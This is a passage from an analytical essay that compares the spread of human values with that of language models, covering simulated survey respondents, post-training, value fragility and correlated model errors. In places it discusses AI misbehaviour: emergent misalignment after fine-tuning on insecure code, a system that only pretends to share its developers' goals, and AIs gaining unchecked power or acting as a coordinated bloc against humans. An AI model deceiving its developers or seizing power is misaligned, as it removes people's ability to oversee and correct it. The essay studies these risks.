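The most direct test of whether one model can reproduce the variation in a human population is to have it answer a survey as many different people. Survey companies now sell answers from such simulated respondents. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, used data on 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They wrote a profile of each person from attributes that included personal values, then had two models answer 15 attitude questions as that person would.

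Suchecki and Florès measured how much of the variation in answers the profile could predict. The table gives the results as shares of the total variance of the human answers. The second and third rows follow from the figures they report.

| Source of variation | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the profile | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Not predictable from the profile | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
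| Total | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The total variation among the simulated Europeans is not much too small, at least with Gemini, but too much of it comes from differences between profiles. The profile explains only a fifth of the variation among real people, so two people with the same age, country, religion and values still disagree about most things, while two simulated people with the same profile mostly agree. Asking the model again doesn't make up the difference, because run-to-run variation amounts to only 12% of the human variation that the profile leaves unexplained.

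Simulated opinions are also more closely correlated with one another than people's opinions are. Suchecki and Florès calculated the effective number of dimensions in the answers to 15 questions, which would be 15 if the answers were unrelated and 1 if a single scale determined them all. It was 9.7 for people and about 5 for each model. The models behaved like someone inferring a stranger's opinions from a few cues. Withholding the three most influential attributes removed about half of the variation due to the profile.

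Other simulations have much less variety. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated World Values Survey respondents had on average 23% to 24% of the human standard deviation, depending on the method, or about 6% of the variance. They came closest to human variety on homosexuality, an issue that divides people in Singapore, with 66% to 70% of the human standard deviation. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026) compared simulated consumers with real ones. The simulated consumers always had less than half of the human standard deviation when the prompt included no evidence from earlier research. Adding evidence raised one model's share from 34% to 40%, or from 35% to 49% with a different prompt layout.

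These results probably differ from those of Suchecki and Florès because the profiles differ. In their study, personal values accounted for more than half of the variation that the profiles produced, and a model that receives only a respondent's age, sex and education lacks that information. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) simulated American voters with GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3 model. In about 80% of demographic groups, more than 95% of the simulated members gave the same answer about abortion. Real members of the same groups disagreed much more often.

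Simulated survey respondents can match the overall answers to each question without resembling real individuals. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) measured how far each real respondent's full set of answers was from the nearest simulated set. On both surveys, every model did worse than a crude method that picked each answer independently at random, in the proportions people had given. Giving models detailed information about individuals helps only a little. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large project that built a "digital twin" of each participant. The twins varied less than the people on 154 of 164 measures, and the correlation between a twin's answers and the participant's was only about 0.2.

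### How training changes a character

Prompts don't change a model's weights, but fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, does. Developers often fine-tune a model to teach it one skill, but its other behaviour can change unexpectedly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which Tosato and colleagues summarise, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code behaved maliciously even when a request had nothing to do with code.

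The view that post-training selects a character suggests an explanation. In a base model's training text, someone who secretly gives people dangerous code is likely to be malicious in other ways too. Training a model to produce such code may therefore strengthen the whole malicious character, because that is easier than changing one habit in an otherwise helpful one. In support of this, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) reports patterns of internal activity that corresponded to a misaligned character and predicted whether a model would show the broad change.

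Researchers find such patterns by comparison. To look for flattery, for example, they can subtract a model's average internal activity during frank answers from its average during flattering ones. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activity, and the further the activity lies along it, the more flattering the answer is likely to be. The axis that Lu and colleagues found between fantastical characters and the Assistant is also such a direction. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues identified directions for several traits, including flattery, and used them to detect shifts in personality during use and to predict unwanted changes from training.

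Adults hardly ever change in a comparable way. It would be very surprising if a course in writing bad software also made someone cruel to strangers. The human correlations suggest that most adults keep roughly the same personality through years of new jobs, friends and misfortunes.

Training can also have narrower effects than developers intend. Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), reported that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Betley and colleagues' finding that narrow training on insecure code can have broad effects, but neither source gives a rate that would let a developer predict whether the effects of training will be narrow or broad. Good behaviour in the situations used for training is therefore weak evidence that the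 model's character has changed.

Zhang and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training moved the average values and reduced the spread. The direction depended on the developer. Qwen models moved almost straight towards the human average, while earlier Llama models moved in a rather different direction. In a small Llama model, a prompt was enough to shift six of the ten values by the researchers' threshold, and two more shifted when the model reasoned first. The remaining two, power and tradition, shifted only when the researchers changed the weights through further training.

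### Where the variety is lost

A base model has learned from millions of writers, so its answers might be expected to vary as much as a crowd's until post-training removes that variety. Parikh's tests of copies from successive stages of training can show whether this happens. Each copy answered each of the 96 one-word prompts 20 times. The table shows the results for one of the models, OLMo 3.1 32B. The last column expresses the variety of answers as the number of equally common answers that would produce it.

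| Stage of training | Answers matching the most common one among other models | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23% | 9.1 |
| After training on example answers | 54% | 2.5 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 58% | 2.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% | 2.1 |

Most of the variety disappeared when developers trained the model on example answers. Part of the drop is superficial, because a base model may continue a prompt without answering it, which adds odd words to the count. To avoid this, Parikh looked at the probabilities the base models gave to a short list of common answers. In 56% to 68% of categories, the base models already ranked the other models' favourite first, compared with 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, this figure was 68% both before and after training on examples, but the favourite's share of the list's total probability rose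 from 0.44 to 0.58.

So the preference for common answers is mostly already in the base model, and post-training makes the model give those answers much more consistently. One exception is "serendipity", which the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never chose in 199 attempts to pick a word but chose 14% of the time after training on examples. Researchers also disagree about which training stage matters most. Parikh cites work by Liu that attributes the loss of variety within a model to training on preferences, but that training made only a small difference in OLMo 3.1 32B.

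Post-training doesn't have to reduce variety this much. Two DeepSeek models share a base model but had different post-training. The version released in March 2025 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while the later V3.2 did so in only 7. Parikh found that much of the difference was in how widely the models sampled, and it shrank when he set the temperature to zero. V3.2's most likely answers were therefore closer to those of other models than its sampled answers suggested.

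All of this concerns single words, and variety in naming trees may not carry over to values. But Zhang and colleagues found that post-training reduced the spread of answers to value questions, which suggests that something similar happens with values.

### The unit to compare with a person

A model can produce more characters than any person could. Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles, and nothing suggests that this was near the limit. But copies of a model mostly don't differ unless they are told to, as people do. In the European survey, the variance among people with the same profile was 0.81 of the total human variance, compared with about 0.10 for repeated runs of a model playing the same profile.

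A model in its default character is therefore closer to one person than to a population, and in some ways it is steadier than a person. The range of roles it can play is a separate quantity with no fixed size, because it grows as researchers try more roles. That range can be compared with the spread of a population only if the roles represent real people in the right proportions. Studies of simulated respondents attempt this, but so far their respondents have varied too little from one another.

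For questions about values, the default character is the sensible unit to study, as long as researchers don't test it only in short, neutral conversations. A questionnaire given at the start of a conversation would miss the later drift that Lu and colleagues found, and the fading roles in *Stable Personas* suggest that one given later might miss it too.

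## Whether human values would also diverge under extreme optimisation

Surveys, games and chatbot experiments measure what people and models value when their options are familiar and they have little power. People who fear an AI catastrophe worry that an AI with values close to ours might behave well on every familiar task, but create a future we would find worthless once it could arrange the world as it liked. If so, how much two sets of values differ matters less than how hard someone pursues them. People's values also differ from one another, so the same reasoning may apply to people.

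### Value fragility

The reasoning goes back largely to Yudkowsky, who argued in 2009 that value is fragile. In steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Some agent will become powerful enough to steer the whole future, and will steer it very hard towards what it values.
2. If its values differ even slightly from human values, that future will contain almost nothing that humans value.
3. An AI's values will differ at least slightly from human values.
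4. So a future that an AI steers will contain almost nothing that humans value.

The second step is the claim of value fragility. Yudkowsky supported it by imagining futures that lack one thing people care about, as Carlsmith recounts in the essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Agents that never got bored might replay one perfect experience forever. Agents that didn't mind losing touch with reality might put everyone into experience machines, imaginary devices that supply a lifetime of pleasant illusions. Agents indifferent to consciousness might build a flourishing civilisation in which nobody feels anything. Yudkowsky thought that more than one change to human values could ruin the future by itself, but not that every change would.

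The theoretical reason to generalise from these examples is extremal Goodhart, in which two measures may be correlated across the options people normally face but not across the stranger options open to a powerful agent. Exam marks reflect understanding fairly well among students who study, but a student who considered every possible way to get full marks might steal the paper. Carlsmith explains that once two sets of values are no longer correlated, the best possible future according to one is no better, according to the other, than a future picked at random. A random arrangement of matter contains no people, music or friendship. Writers on AI risk often call such an outcome "paperclips", after a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into them. Carlsmith adds that the argument is incomplete without an account of when and why the correlation fails.

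### Putting a person in place of the AI

The four steps do not depend on the agent being artificial. If we replace "an AI" with "another person", the third step becomes almost certain, since two random people from one country typically differ by more than a standard deviation on a given value. The conclusion is then that a future steered by anyone else would be nearly worthless to you.

The economist Robin Hanson made a version of this point against people who worry about AI. In a comment on the paper *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson (2012) observed that values change faster when technology does. People then see more change in one lifetime, so the old increasingly have to live among younger and more powerful people whose values they dislike. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Hanson assumed that culture can change people's values greatly, that it has changed roughly in step with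 the economy, and that the economy will soon change more than fifty times faster. Hanson extrapolated that our descendants would be "unaligned" with or without AI.

Hanson saw the feared future as different from this default one in that the AI is made of metal and mathematics, gains power much faster, and acts alone, so it has less reason to respect the property of obsolete humans. He doubted that the material could matter much. He also reported that most people who answered him worried far more about unaligned AI than about unaligned humans because they presumed that humans would share more of their values, but they could hardly explain why. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he added that future AIs are our descendants rather than invading aliens, and that fighting one's descendants because they are strange is an evolutionary mistake.

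Calling AIs descendants doesn't settle whether their values would be good, and people who dread a future without anything they love aren't misunderstanding evolution. But Hanson is right that people who fear AI more than they fear future humans should explain why. Part of the explanation is that genetic recombination keeps complex inherited machinery nearly universal among humans. Our descendants would keep that machinery as long as they reproduced in the usual way, however much their culture changed, but nothing guarantees that an AI would have it.

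People disagree about how tightly that machinery limits human values. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz recounts an exchange in which the AI researcher Katja Grace suggested that people have a stable core of values, such as experiencing happiness, beneath the ones that change. Hanson replied that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that the main lesson of anthropology is how far human values can vary. Surveys partly support both views, though forty years is a short period over which to test a claim about all possible cultures. Attitudes to obedience and tolerance have changed a lot in that time, but most nations still rank benevolence near the top and power at the bottom.

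### Human paperclippers

In response to Hanson's challenge, Carlsmith looked for humans whose values would diverge if pursued to the extreme. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians care only, or mainly, about reducing suffering. The two groups agree about most practical questions and often have similar habits of thought. But given unlimited power, a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, and the strictest negative utilitarian would prefer it empty.

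Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss or of experience machines, two of Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future. If they still held these views after careful thought, they would be to Yudkowsky what the paperclip-making AI is to everyone else. Even people who share a moral theory might diverge. Classical utilitarians could disagree slightly about which state of pleasure is best, and each would then fill the universe with a kind of pleasure the others considered second-rate.

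Selfishness also makes people's values diverge, even without philosophical disagreement. Two perfect egoists might answer every question on a values survey identically and still want incompatible futures, because each means a different person by "me". Milder partiality towards one's family or nation has a similar effect.

Carlsmith takes the reasoning to an absurd conclusion. If a slight difference in values is enough to ruin the future, you can't trust anyone else with it, or even your later self, because reading a book or falling in love might change you slightly. Carlsmith doesn't believe this and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either, but thinks that anyone who accepts the argument about AI must explain why it doesn't also apply to other people.

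### When a strong correlation is enough

A simple calculation shows that slight differences and a powerful agent are not enough to produce fragility. Suppose Mira and Tom each rate a million possible futures. Both sets of ratings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and together they follow a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation ρ. Mira picks her favourite. The best of a million draws from a bell curve is on average 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, so

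Tom's expected rating of Mira's favourite = 4.86ρ

If ρ = 0.9, this is 4.38. Tom would have got 4.86 by choosing for himself, so he keeps 90% of the attainable value, measured from the average future. He would prefer only about six of the million futures to one he rated 4.38. He still keeps 90% if the search widens to a billion futures, where the best is about 6.09 standard deviations above the average.

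Fragility therefore requires the correlation to fail among extreme futures even though it holds among ordinary ones. This can happen if Mira's rating equals Tom's plus a difference that is unrelated to Tom's rating and heavy-tailed, meaning that very large differences are rare but far more common than on a bell curve. Wealth, unlike height, is heavy-tailed. Some people are a thousand times richer than average, but nobody is twice the average height.

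The next table compares two cases in which Mira's and Tom's ratings have an overall correlation of 0.9 and the differences between them have a standard deviation of 0.48. The differences follow a bell curve in one case and a heavy-tailed curve (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom) in the other.

| | Bell-curve differences | Heavy-tailed differences |
|---|---|---|
| Median difference between their ratings | 0.33 | 0.21 |
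| Tom's expected rating of Mira's favourite of a million | 4.38 | 0.12 |
| Share of attainable value Tom keeps, a million futures | 90% | 2.5% |
| Share of attainable value Tom keeps, a billion futures | 90% | 0.2% |

In the heavy-tailed case, Mira and Tom agree more closely about a typical future. But Mira rates about 190 of the million futures at least 5 standard deviations higher than Tom does, and she typically rates her favourite about 30 higher. A future reaches the top of her list because they disagree enormously about it, so Tom's rating of it is close to average. Searching through more futures makes her favourite worse for him.

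Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a similar result about training language models. Developers often train a model to get high scores from a reward system that learned from human feedback and therefore makes errors. To limit the damage, they penalise the model for straying from the base model's behaviour. If the errors are light-tailed, as on a bell curve, loosening the penalty lets the best-scoring models become arbitrarily useful. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some models can get arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than the base model.

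How bad this is depends on how good the average option is. A base model's average output is at least readable text, whereas an average arrangement of all the matter in the universe is lifeless. The result reverses if the part of their values that two people share has heavier tails than the part on which they differ. Some futures might be enormously good by both people's standards, and if so, a hard search would find them.

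We can't learn from surveys which case describes human beings, because they cover riches, friends and obedience rather than ways to use a galaxy. Carlsmith quotes an analogy by the blogger Scott Alexander that suggests human values would diverge. Several train lines in the San Francisco area share some stations, and a passenger travelling between those stations can take any of the lines. Further on, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Moral theories likewise all support giving to charity and not robbing the poor, because people built them to fit those cases. At the extremes, Alexander thinks, utilitarianism recommends filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality recommends singing praises forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

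Alexander's examples are theories, though, and most people don't live by a theory. A utilitarian faced with the plan for the rats might well decide that something had gone wrong. The divergence appears only if people turn their values into one consistent formula and then accept whatever it implies.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022), of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that agents have to become maximisers. A thermostat regulates temperature without trying to control the energy supply, and a person can consistently keep their house tidy without wanting to tidy everything else. Grace thinks that employers and customers may often prefer systems that behave predictably to ones that maximise. If she is right, the first step of the argument is weaker for both AIs and people, so her point gives no reason to fear one more than the other. The outcome would also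 depend partly on which systems developers choose to build.

### Which small differences matter

Grace also objects to the step from slightly different values to a worthless future. Yudkowsky's examples all remove some part of human values entirely. She compares this with arguing that human faces are fragile because a face without a nose no longer looks human. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, just as a philosopher listing human values from memory may forget boredom. But programs that learned from photographs can generate convincing faces, almost always with noses. Grace expects a system that learned values from many examples to make similarly small errors, such as giving slightly too much weight to satisfaction and too little to joy.

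An invented case makes her point precise. Suppose Tom cares about happiness and variety, and values a future at

value = *h*^0.4 × *v*^0.6

where *h* and *v* are the shares of all resources that go to each. Tom's ideal is to spend 40% on happiness and 60% on variety. Mira's exponents are the other way round, so she would spend 60% on happiness and 40% on variety. Tom values her ideal future at 0.470 and his own at 0.510, which means he keeps 92% of the value even though she has reversed his priorities. If a third person, Ivo, cares only about happiness, he will spend nothing on variety, and Tom will value Ivo's ideal future at exactly zero. Yudkowsky's claim about a missing component and Grace's claim about small errors can therefore both be true.

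The damage is also unequal. Ivo loses only part of what he wants if Tom is in charge, because Tom still spends 40% on happiness. In general, people who care about the most things stand to lose the most when someone else is in charge.

Most of the differences that surveys have found among people are in how much weight they give to the same values. Schwartz's ten values appear everywhere, in roughly the same order. But Carlsmith's friends who would accept an experience machine are closer to Ivo, and a person with severe psychopathy may lack concern for others altogether. So most human differences, though not all, are in harmless directions. The danger with an AI is that it might lack a whole component of human values.

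Grace also argues that human values cover a range, since people would probably still disagree after long reflection. A future controlled by an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse for you, in expectation, than one controlled by another human. She concludes that perfect alignment is unnecessary and that the practical question is how close is close enough. She concedes that her optimism fails if training produces a system that understands what its developers want but only pretends to want it, because such a system's real goals could be anything.

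The analogy with faces is also weak because a program that generates faces produces typical ones, and nobody asks it for the most face-like image possible. A classifier can label an altered photograph of a gorilla a school bus, which suggests that the most face-like image might not look like a face. A system may judge ordinary cases well and extreme ones badly, and a powerful agent would be choosing among extremes. A better test of Grace's view would be to have a capable system search hard for the outcome it considers best, and then ask people what they think of it.

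### Whether reflection brings people together

People usually distinguish humans from AIs by predicting that humans who start with different values would come to agree if they could reflect for long enough with good information. Carlsmith regards this as a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has properly defended.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines the case that human values would converge. Many apparent moral disagreements are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. The essay cites Bostrom's suggestion that moral questions may stay unresolved because human brains are bad at philosophy, in which case superintelligent advisers might resolve them. Views on slavery, democracy and the status of women have also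 moved in the same direction in much of the world.

Forethought finds these reasons weak. People now agree about the importance of health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. If everyone had plenty of both, people would turn to what they want for its own sake, and they might agree less about that. Pressure to conform also makes views look more alike than they are. Under pressure from the American government, the Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. We would also expect the past to seem to have moved towards our values, since we judge it by them.

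The essay compares moral reflection to a walk. People who set off from the same spot are still close together after 10 metres, whichever way they go, but may not be after 100 miles. Two people whose directions differ by 10 degrees are 1.7 metres apart after 10 metres and about 17 miles apart after 100 miles. On this view, people agree now mostly because they have done little reflecting.

The picture assumes that the walkers are on open ground. If they were in a valley and always went downhill, they would meet at the bottom wherever they started. Reflection is like this only if something draws different people to the same answer. Facts do this for beliefs, because someone with false beliefs eventually runs into evidence against them. Yudkowsky holds that nothing similar corrects an agent's basic goals, and this is one of his main reasons for expecting AIs' values to go astray. Carlsmith replies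 that if reality doesn't correct an AI's basic goals, it doesn't correct those of humans like Mira either.

Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts that could correct diverging values. Forethought argues that convergence is doubtful either way. If there are moral facts, most people may find the truth so strange that they refuse to act on it. If there are none, people have many choices to make during reflection, such as how to trade one good against another, and no reason to make them in the same way. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that nobody has had yet.

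I think human values are more likely to converge than this suggests on questions where people share the relevant feelings, such as whether torture is bad, and less likely to converge on questions about new kinds of experience, where shared feelings give no guidance.

The comparison between people and AIs depends on why human values would converge as well as whether they would. If reason alone led everyone to the same values, it would presumably lead a capable AI to them too, and there would be less to fear from either. If people reached wholly different values through reflection, both would be frightening. Only convergence that depends on a human starting point would make humans safe and AIs dangerous. This is possible, since people share emotions that an AI may lack, but it is a narrower claim than people usually make. Language models complicate it because they learned from human writing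 and may start closer to us than a mind built from nothing.

### Reflection could overturn what people share

People might also come to agree, after reflection, on something that few of them now want. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider arguments that use the origin of our values to cast doubt on them. They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that somebody once gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. We may be in the same position about morality if natural selection shaped our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and not because they were correct.

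Philosophers have used some of these arguments against particular values, such as egoism, the desire for retribution and the preference for our own species, and others against all moral values. Dale and Saad stress that the arguments are extremely controversial, but think they matter even if they are unsound, because a person or machine might find them convincing on reflection. Defining good values as those that people would hold with full information doesn't avoid the problem, because full information includes the evolutionary history.

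The shared evolution that makes human minds alike therefore gives a reflective person a reason to distrust what those minds have in common. If everybody accepted the argument against egoism, Bob and Sally would stop wanting incompatible futures, but if Sally accepted it and Bob didn't, reflection would drive them further apart. A person who extended the argument to every value that grew out of tribal loyalty might also stop giving special importance to family and friends, which most people would consider a loss.

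This weakens the idea that human values are safe and fixed, and that only AIs can depart from them. Dale and Saad argue that an AI should err towards changing its values too little, because it can make up for a delay later but might never undo a catastrophe. The same advice would suit a human with great power.

### Values that limited resources can satisfy

In the calculations about Mira and Tom, one of them decides everything. If some values can be satisfied with limited resources, slightly different people could each get nearly all they want from a divided future. Forethought imagines that most people want a pleasant version of ordinary human life, and a minority wants as much happiness in the universe as possible. The majority could have our galaxy and the minority all the others. If there were 1,000 galaxies, the minority would get 99.9% of its ideal, and the majority would lose almost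 nothing, because it would have no use for the other 999.

The arrangement requires one of the groups to be satiable. Most people's wishes for themselves seem satiable, since a tenth house adds less than the first. But someone could coherently want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want more galaxies than a rival has. People spend extra wealth on whichever wish is hardest to satisfy, and that wish need not be generous. Forethought calculates that billionaires give away about 50 billion dollars a year, around 6% of what their 16 trillion dollars would earn at a 5% return. This is weak evidence about people with galaxies to spend, but it doesn't suggest that people become mostly generous once they have more than they need.

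Satiable values help only if whoever holds power is willing or forced to share. A ruler who wanted only one galaxy would need just a slight concern for others to let them use the rest, but a ruler with even one insatiable wish would not leave the rest free. Carlsmith also asks why, if satiable values make humans safe for each other, developers couldn't give them to AIs. Nobody has shown that they couldn't, though nobody knows how to check whether they had succeeded. Satiability therefore doesn't neatly separate humans from AIs.

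### People compared with an indifferent AI

A future can be far from someone's ideal and still be much better than an empty universe. Carlsmith thinks that a great many humans, if they somehow gained total power, would do far better than an AI that cared only about paperclips, because they would be less likely to kill everyone and more likely to create a world that is good to live in.

This seems right for most people, because someone who enjoys company and pities the injured has reason to want other people to survive, whatever their ethical theory. It isn't right for everyone. Stalin, whom Carlsmith mentions, had human genes and a human childhood, and a consistent negative utilitarian might prefer that nobody existed. Even confidence about the average person is based on how people behave when others can stop them. The comparison is also with a completely indifferent AI. An AI with recognisable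 but distorted human concerns would come closer to matching humans, and some humans would do worse than that AI.

Yudkowsky's own position is more moderate than the argument about slight differences suggests. He claimed that a good future requires a detailed inheritance from human morality, which leaves open whether every human who has it could be trusted. In 2004 he proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, where those wishes agree. This plan, which he called coherent extrapolated volition, allows for disagreement among humans but depends on enough agreement remaining.

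Yudkowsky is impatient with people who respond to the risk of AI by asking whose values the AI should have. He thinks that if everybody is about to die, quarrelling over this is like fighting over a poisoned banana. That is a reasonable view of priorities for anyone who expects AI to kill us all, but it assumes that the argument for expecting this doesn't rest on a standard that humans would also fail.

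In more recent writing, Carlsmith describes two ways to build a safe superintelligence. One is an AI that wants exactly what we would want after reflection, so that it can safely run the future without accepting correction. The other is a corrigible AI, which lets people correct it although its values are imperfect. He points out that hardly any human would meet either standard, because nobody wants exactly what everyone else would want, and most people with great power would resist correction. He takes this as a reason to think about the balance of power as well as values.

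## Power, copying and trust as explanations of the different worry

People with opposed values mostly live together without disaster because none of them can impose their values on everyone else. A baker who thinks all other religions are evil can refuse to decorate a cake, but he can't abolish those religions. Carlsmith suggests that much of the supposed problem of AI values is about this balance of power. Nobody knows what their neighbours would do as superintelligent rulers of the universe, and people have set up their societies partly so that they never have to find out. Elections, courts and competitors limit what anyone can do. Shared moral norms also help, but Carlsmith doesn't think people ever had one common set of goals.

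On this view, the danger from an agent is roughly the chance that it gains unchecked power multiplied by the chance that it would then do something terrible. If a neighbour has a one in a billion chance of gaining such power, the danger from him is at most one in a billion, however bad his values are. Someone who thinks an AI has a 10% chance of gaining it has good reason to ask about the AI's values in detail, even if they are no stranger than the neighbour's.

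Carlsmith thinks people sometimes take false comfort in the idea that a balance of power will survive because there will be many AI systems with different values. If some AIs wanted as many staples as possible and others as many drawing pins, they might keep each other in check, and none of them would care what happened to people. Yudkowsky assumes that AIs will be so much stronger than humans that humans will have almost nothing to offer in trade and no way to defend themselves. The AIs might then strike bargains that leave humans out. The Berlin conference of 1884–85 is a partial parallel, since European states peacefully agreed there on rules for claiming territory in Africa and no African state had a seat.

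Carlsmith concludes that agents who care about people need enough power to protect themselves, though they don't need to rule. The balance of power therefore affects how much anyone's values matter, but it doesn't replace values as an explanation, because they still determine what happens if that balance fails.

### The population growth objection

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay accepted that people would probably fare badly if every powerful agent were indifferent to them, but rejected the stronger claim that each additional agent with different values makes things worse. If human values also diverge, that claim implies that ordinary population growth is bad for everyone already alive, because each newcomer reduces their share of the world's power. Yet few people would think they would be better off on an Earth with 800 million inhabitants instead of 8 billion.

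The commenter then applied the same reasoning to AI, suggesting that 8 billion humans might be no worse off living alongside 72 billion AIs of human ability or 8 billion AIs each nine times as powerful as a person. In both cases humans would hold only a tenth of the total power.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that losing a share of power is bad in itself, because what people can do with their lives depends on much more than their share. Someone in a world of 8 billion has a tenth of the influence they would have in a world of 800 million, but they can take medicines that the smaller population might never have developed.

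Population growth is gentle, though, in ways that the arrival of AIs may not be. At 1% a year, a population takes about 230 years to grow tenfold, while a company can multiply the copies of a model as fast as it can pay for computers. Children spend about two decades learning the local language, laws and manners from older people before they have much power. They need the same air and food as everyone else, and nearly all of them come to care somewhat about others. Societies cope when about one adult in a hundred is a psychopath, but hardly anyone would welcome a tenfold increase in population made up entirely of psychopaths.

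The commenter allowed for much of this and said that things could end very badly if the AIs were warlike, poorly integrated into human culture or natural allies against humans. The objection depends heavily on these exceptions, because people who fear AI usually expect at least one of them to apply.

It especially matters whether the newcomers act together. Suppose a parliament has ten old members who always vote together, and 91 new members join. If each new member votes independently and at random, the old members decide the outcome about 70% of the time, because the newcomers usually split closely enough for ten votes to settle it. If the 91 newcomers are copies that always vote the same way, the old members never decide the outcome.

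Copies wouldn't necessarily form such a bloc. If each cared only about its own survival, their identical values would set them against each other, as happens with human egoists. But if they all wanted the same thing for the world, they would have little reason to oppose one another.

### Why errors cancel in a varied crowd

Copies can also cause trouble without cooperating, simply by making the same mistakes. Suppose that each of *N* agents judges the same matter, and that each agent's error is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, then

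variance of the average error = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*]

This follows from adding the *N* variances, each σ², and the *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, each ρσ², and dividing by *N*². As the group grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks because errors specific to individual agents cancel, while the first term stays the same because all the agents share that part of the error.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the average, 10 agents | Standard deviation of the average, 1,000 agents | Independent agents that 1,000 are worth |
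|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32σ | 0.03σ | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.38σ | 0.23σ | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0.53σ | 0.45σ | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.95σ | 0.95σ | 1.1 |

The last column, *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ], is the number of independent agents whose average would be as reliable as the group's. Suppose that serious harm follows only if the group's average error exceeds σ in one particular direction. If errors follow a bell curve, a lone agent would err this much 16% of the time. A group of 1,000 would do so 15% of the time with a correlation of 0.9, and about once in 200,000 times with a correlation of 0.05.

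### How far models share their errors

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate between copies of one model. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions that require a rough numerical estimate. The errors had a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same model and 0.591 between two answers from different models. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. The reduction would have been at least 74% if the copies' errors had been independent and without a common bias.

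The researchers also let copies see each other's answers and revise their own over three rounds. This reduced the dispersion of the answers by 93% but hardly changed the error the copies shared. Agreement among copies after a discussion is therefore poor evidence that they are right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) similarly found that ten ratings of one item by the same model carried about as much information as one or two independent ratings.

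The models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested had at most 72 billion weights, but more capable models seem to share more of their errors. For *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, even though the models came from three companies. For five small open-weight models, the correlation was 0.20. On a second set of examples, about safety, the three large models were right only 71% of the time on average, and the correlation was 0.60.

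Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and designs. This matches the growing agreement that Nakayashiki and Watanabe found among newer models.

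None of this shows that models are worse than people in this respect without a human comparison. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides one. Nine models from seven families did tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had judged each item. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The table compares these results with those for the other groups. The correlations for people are calculated from Kohli's estimates of how many independent votes ten people are worth.

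| Group | Correlation of errors | Independent agents it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty answers from one small model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Three leading models as judges | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models, in Kohli's three main tests | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Ten people, in the same three tests | 0.08–0.16 | 4.0–5.8 |

The human figures are probably too favourable. Kohli counted the majority opinion of the 100 people as the right answer, so a mistake that most of them shared could never count as an error. Kohli also treated the people as interchangeable instead of following individuals from item to item.

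A larger gap in forecasting is even less certain. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probabilities of 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so all the errors on a question contain the same outcome, which raises their correlation. If half of the events happened, and two forecasters each picked probabilities at random with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. The human range comes from earlier research that may have measured something else.

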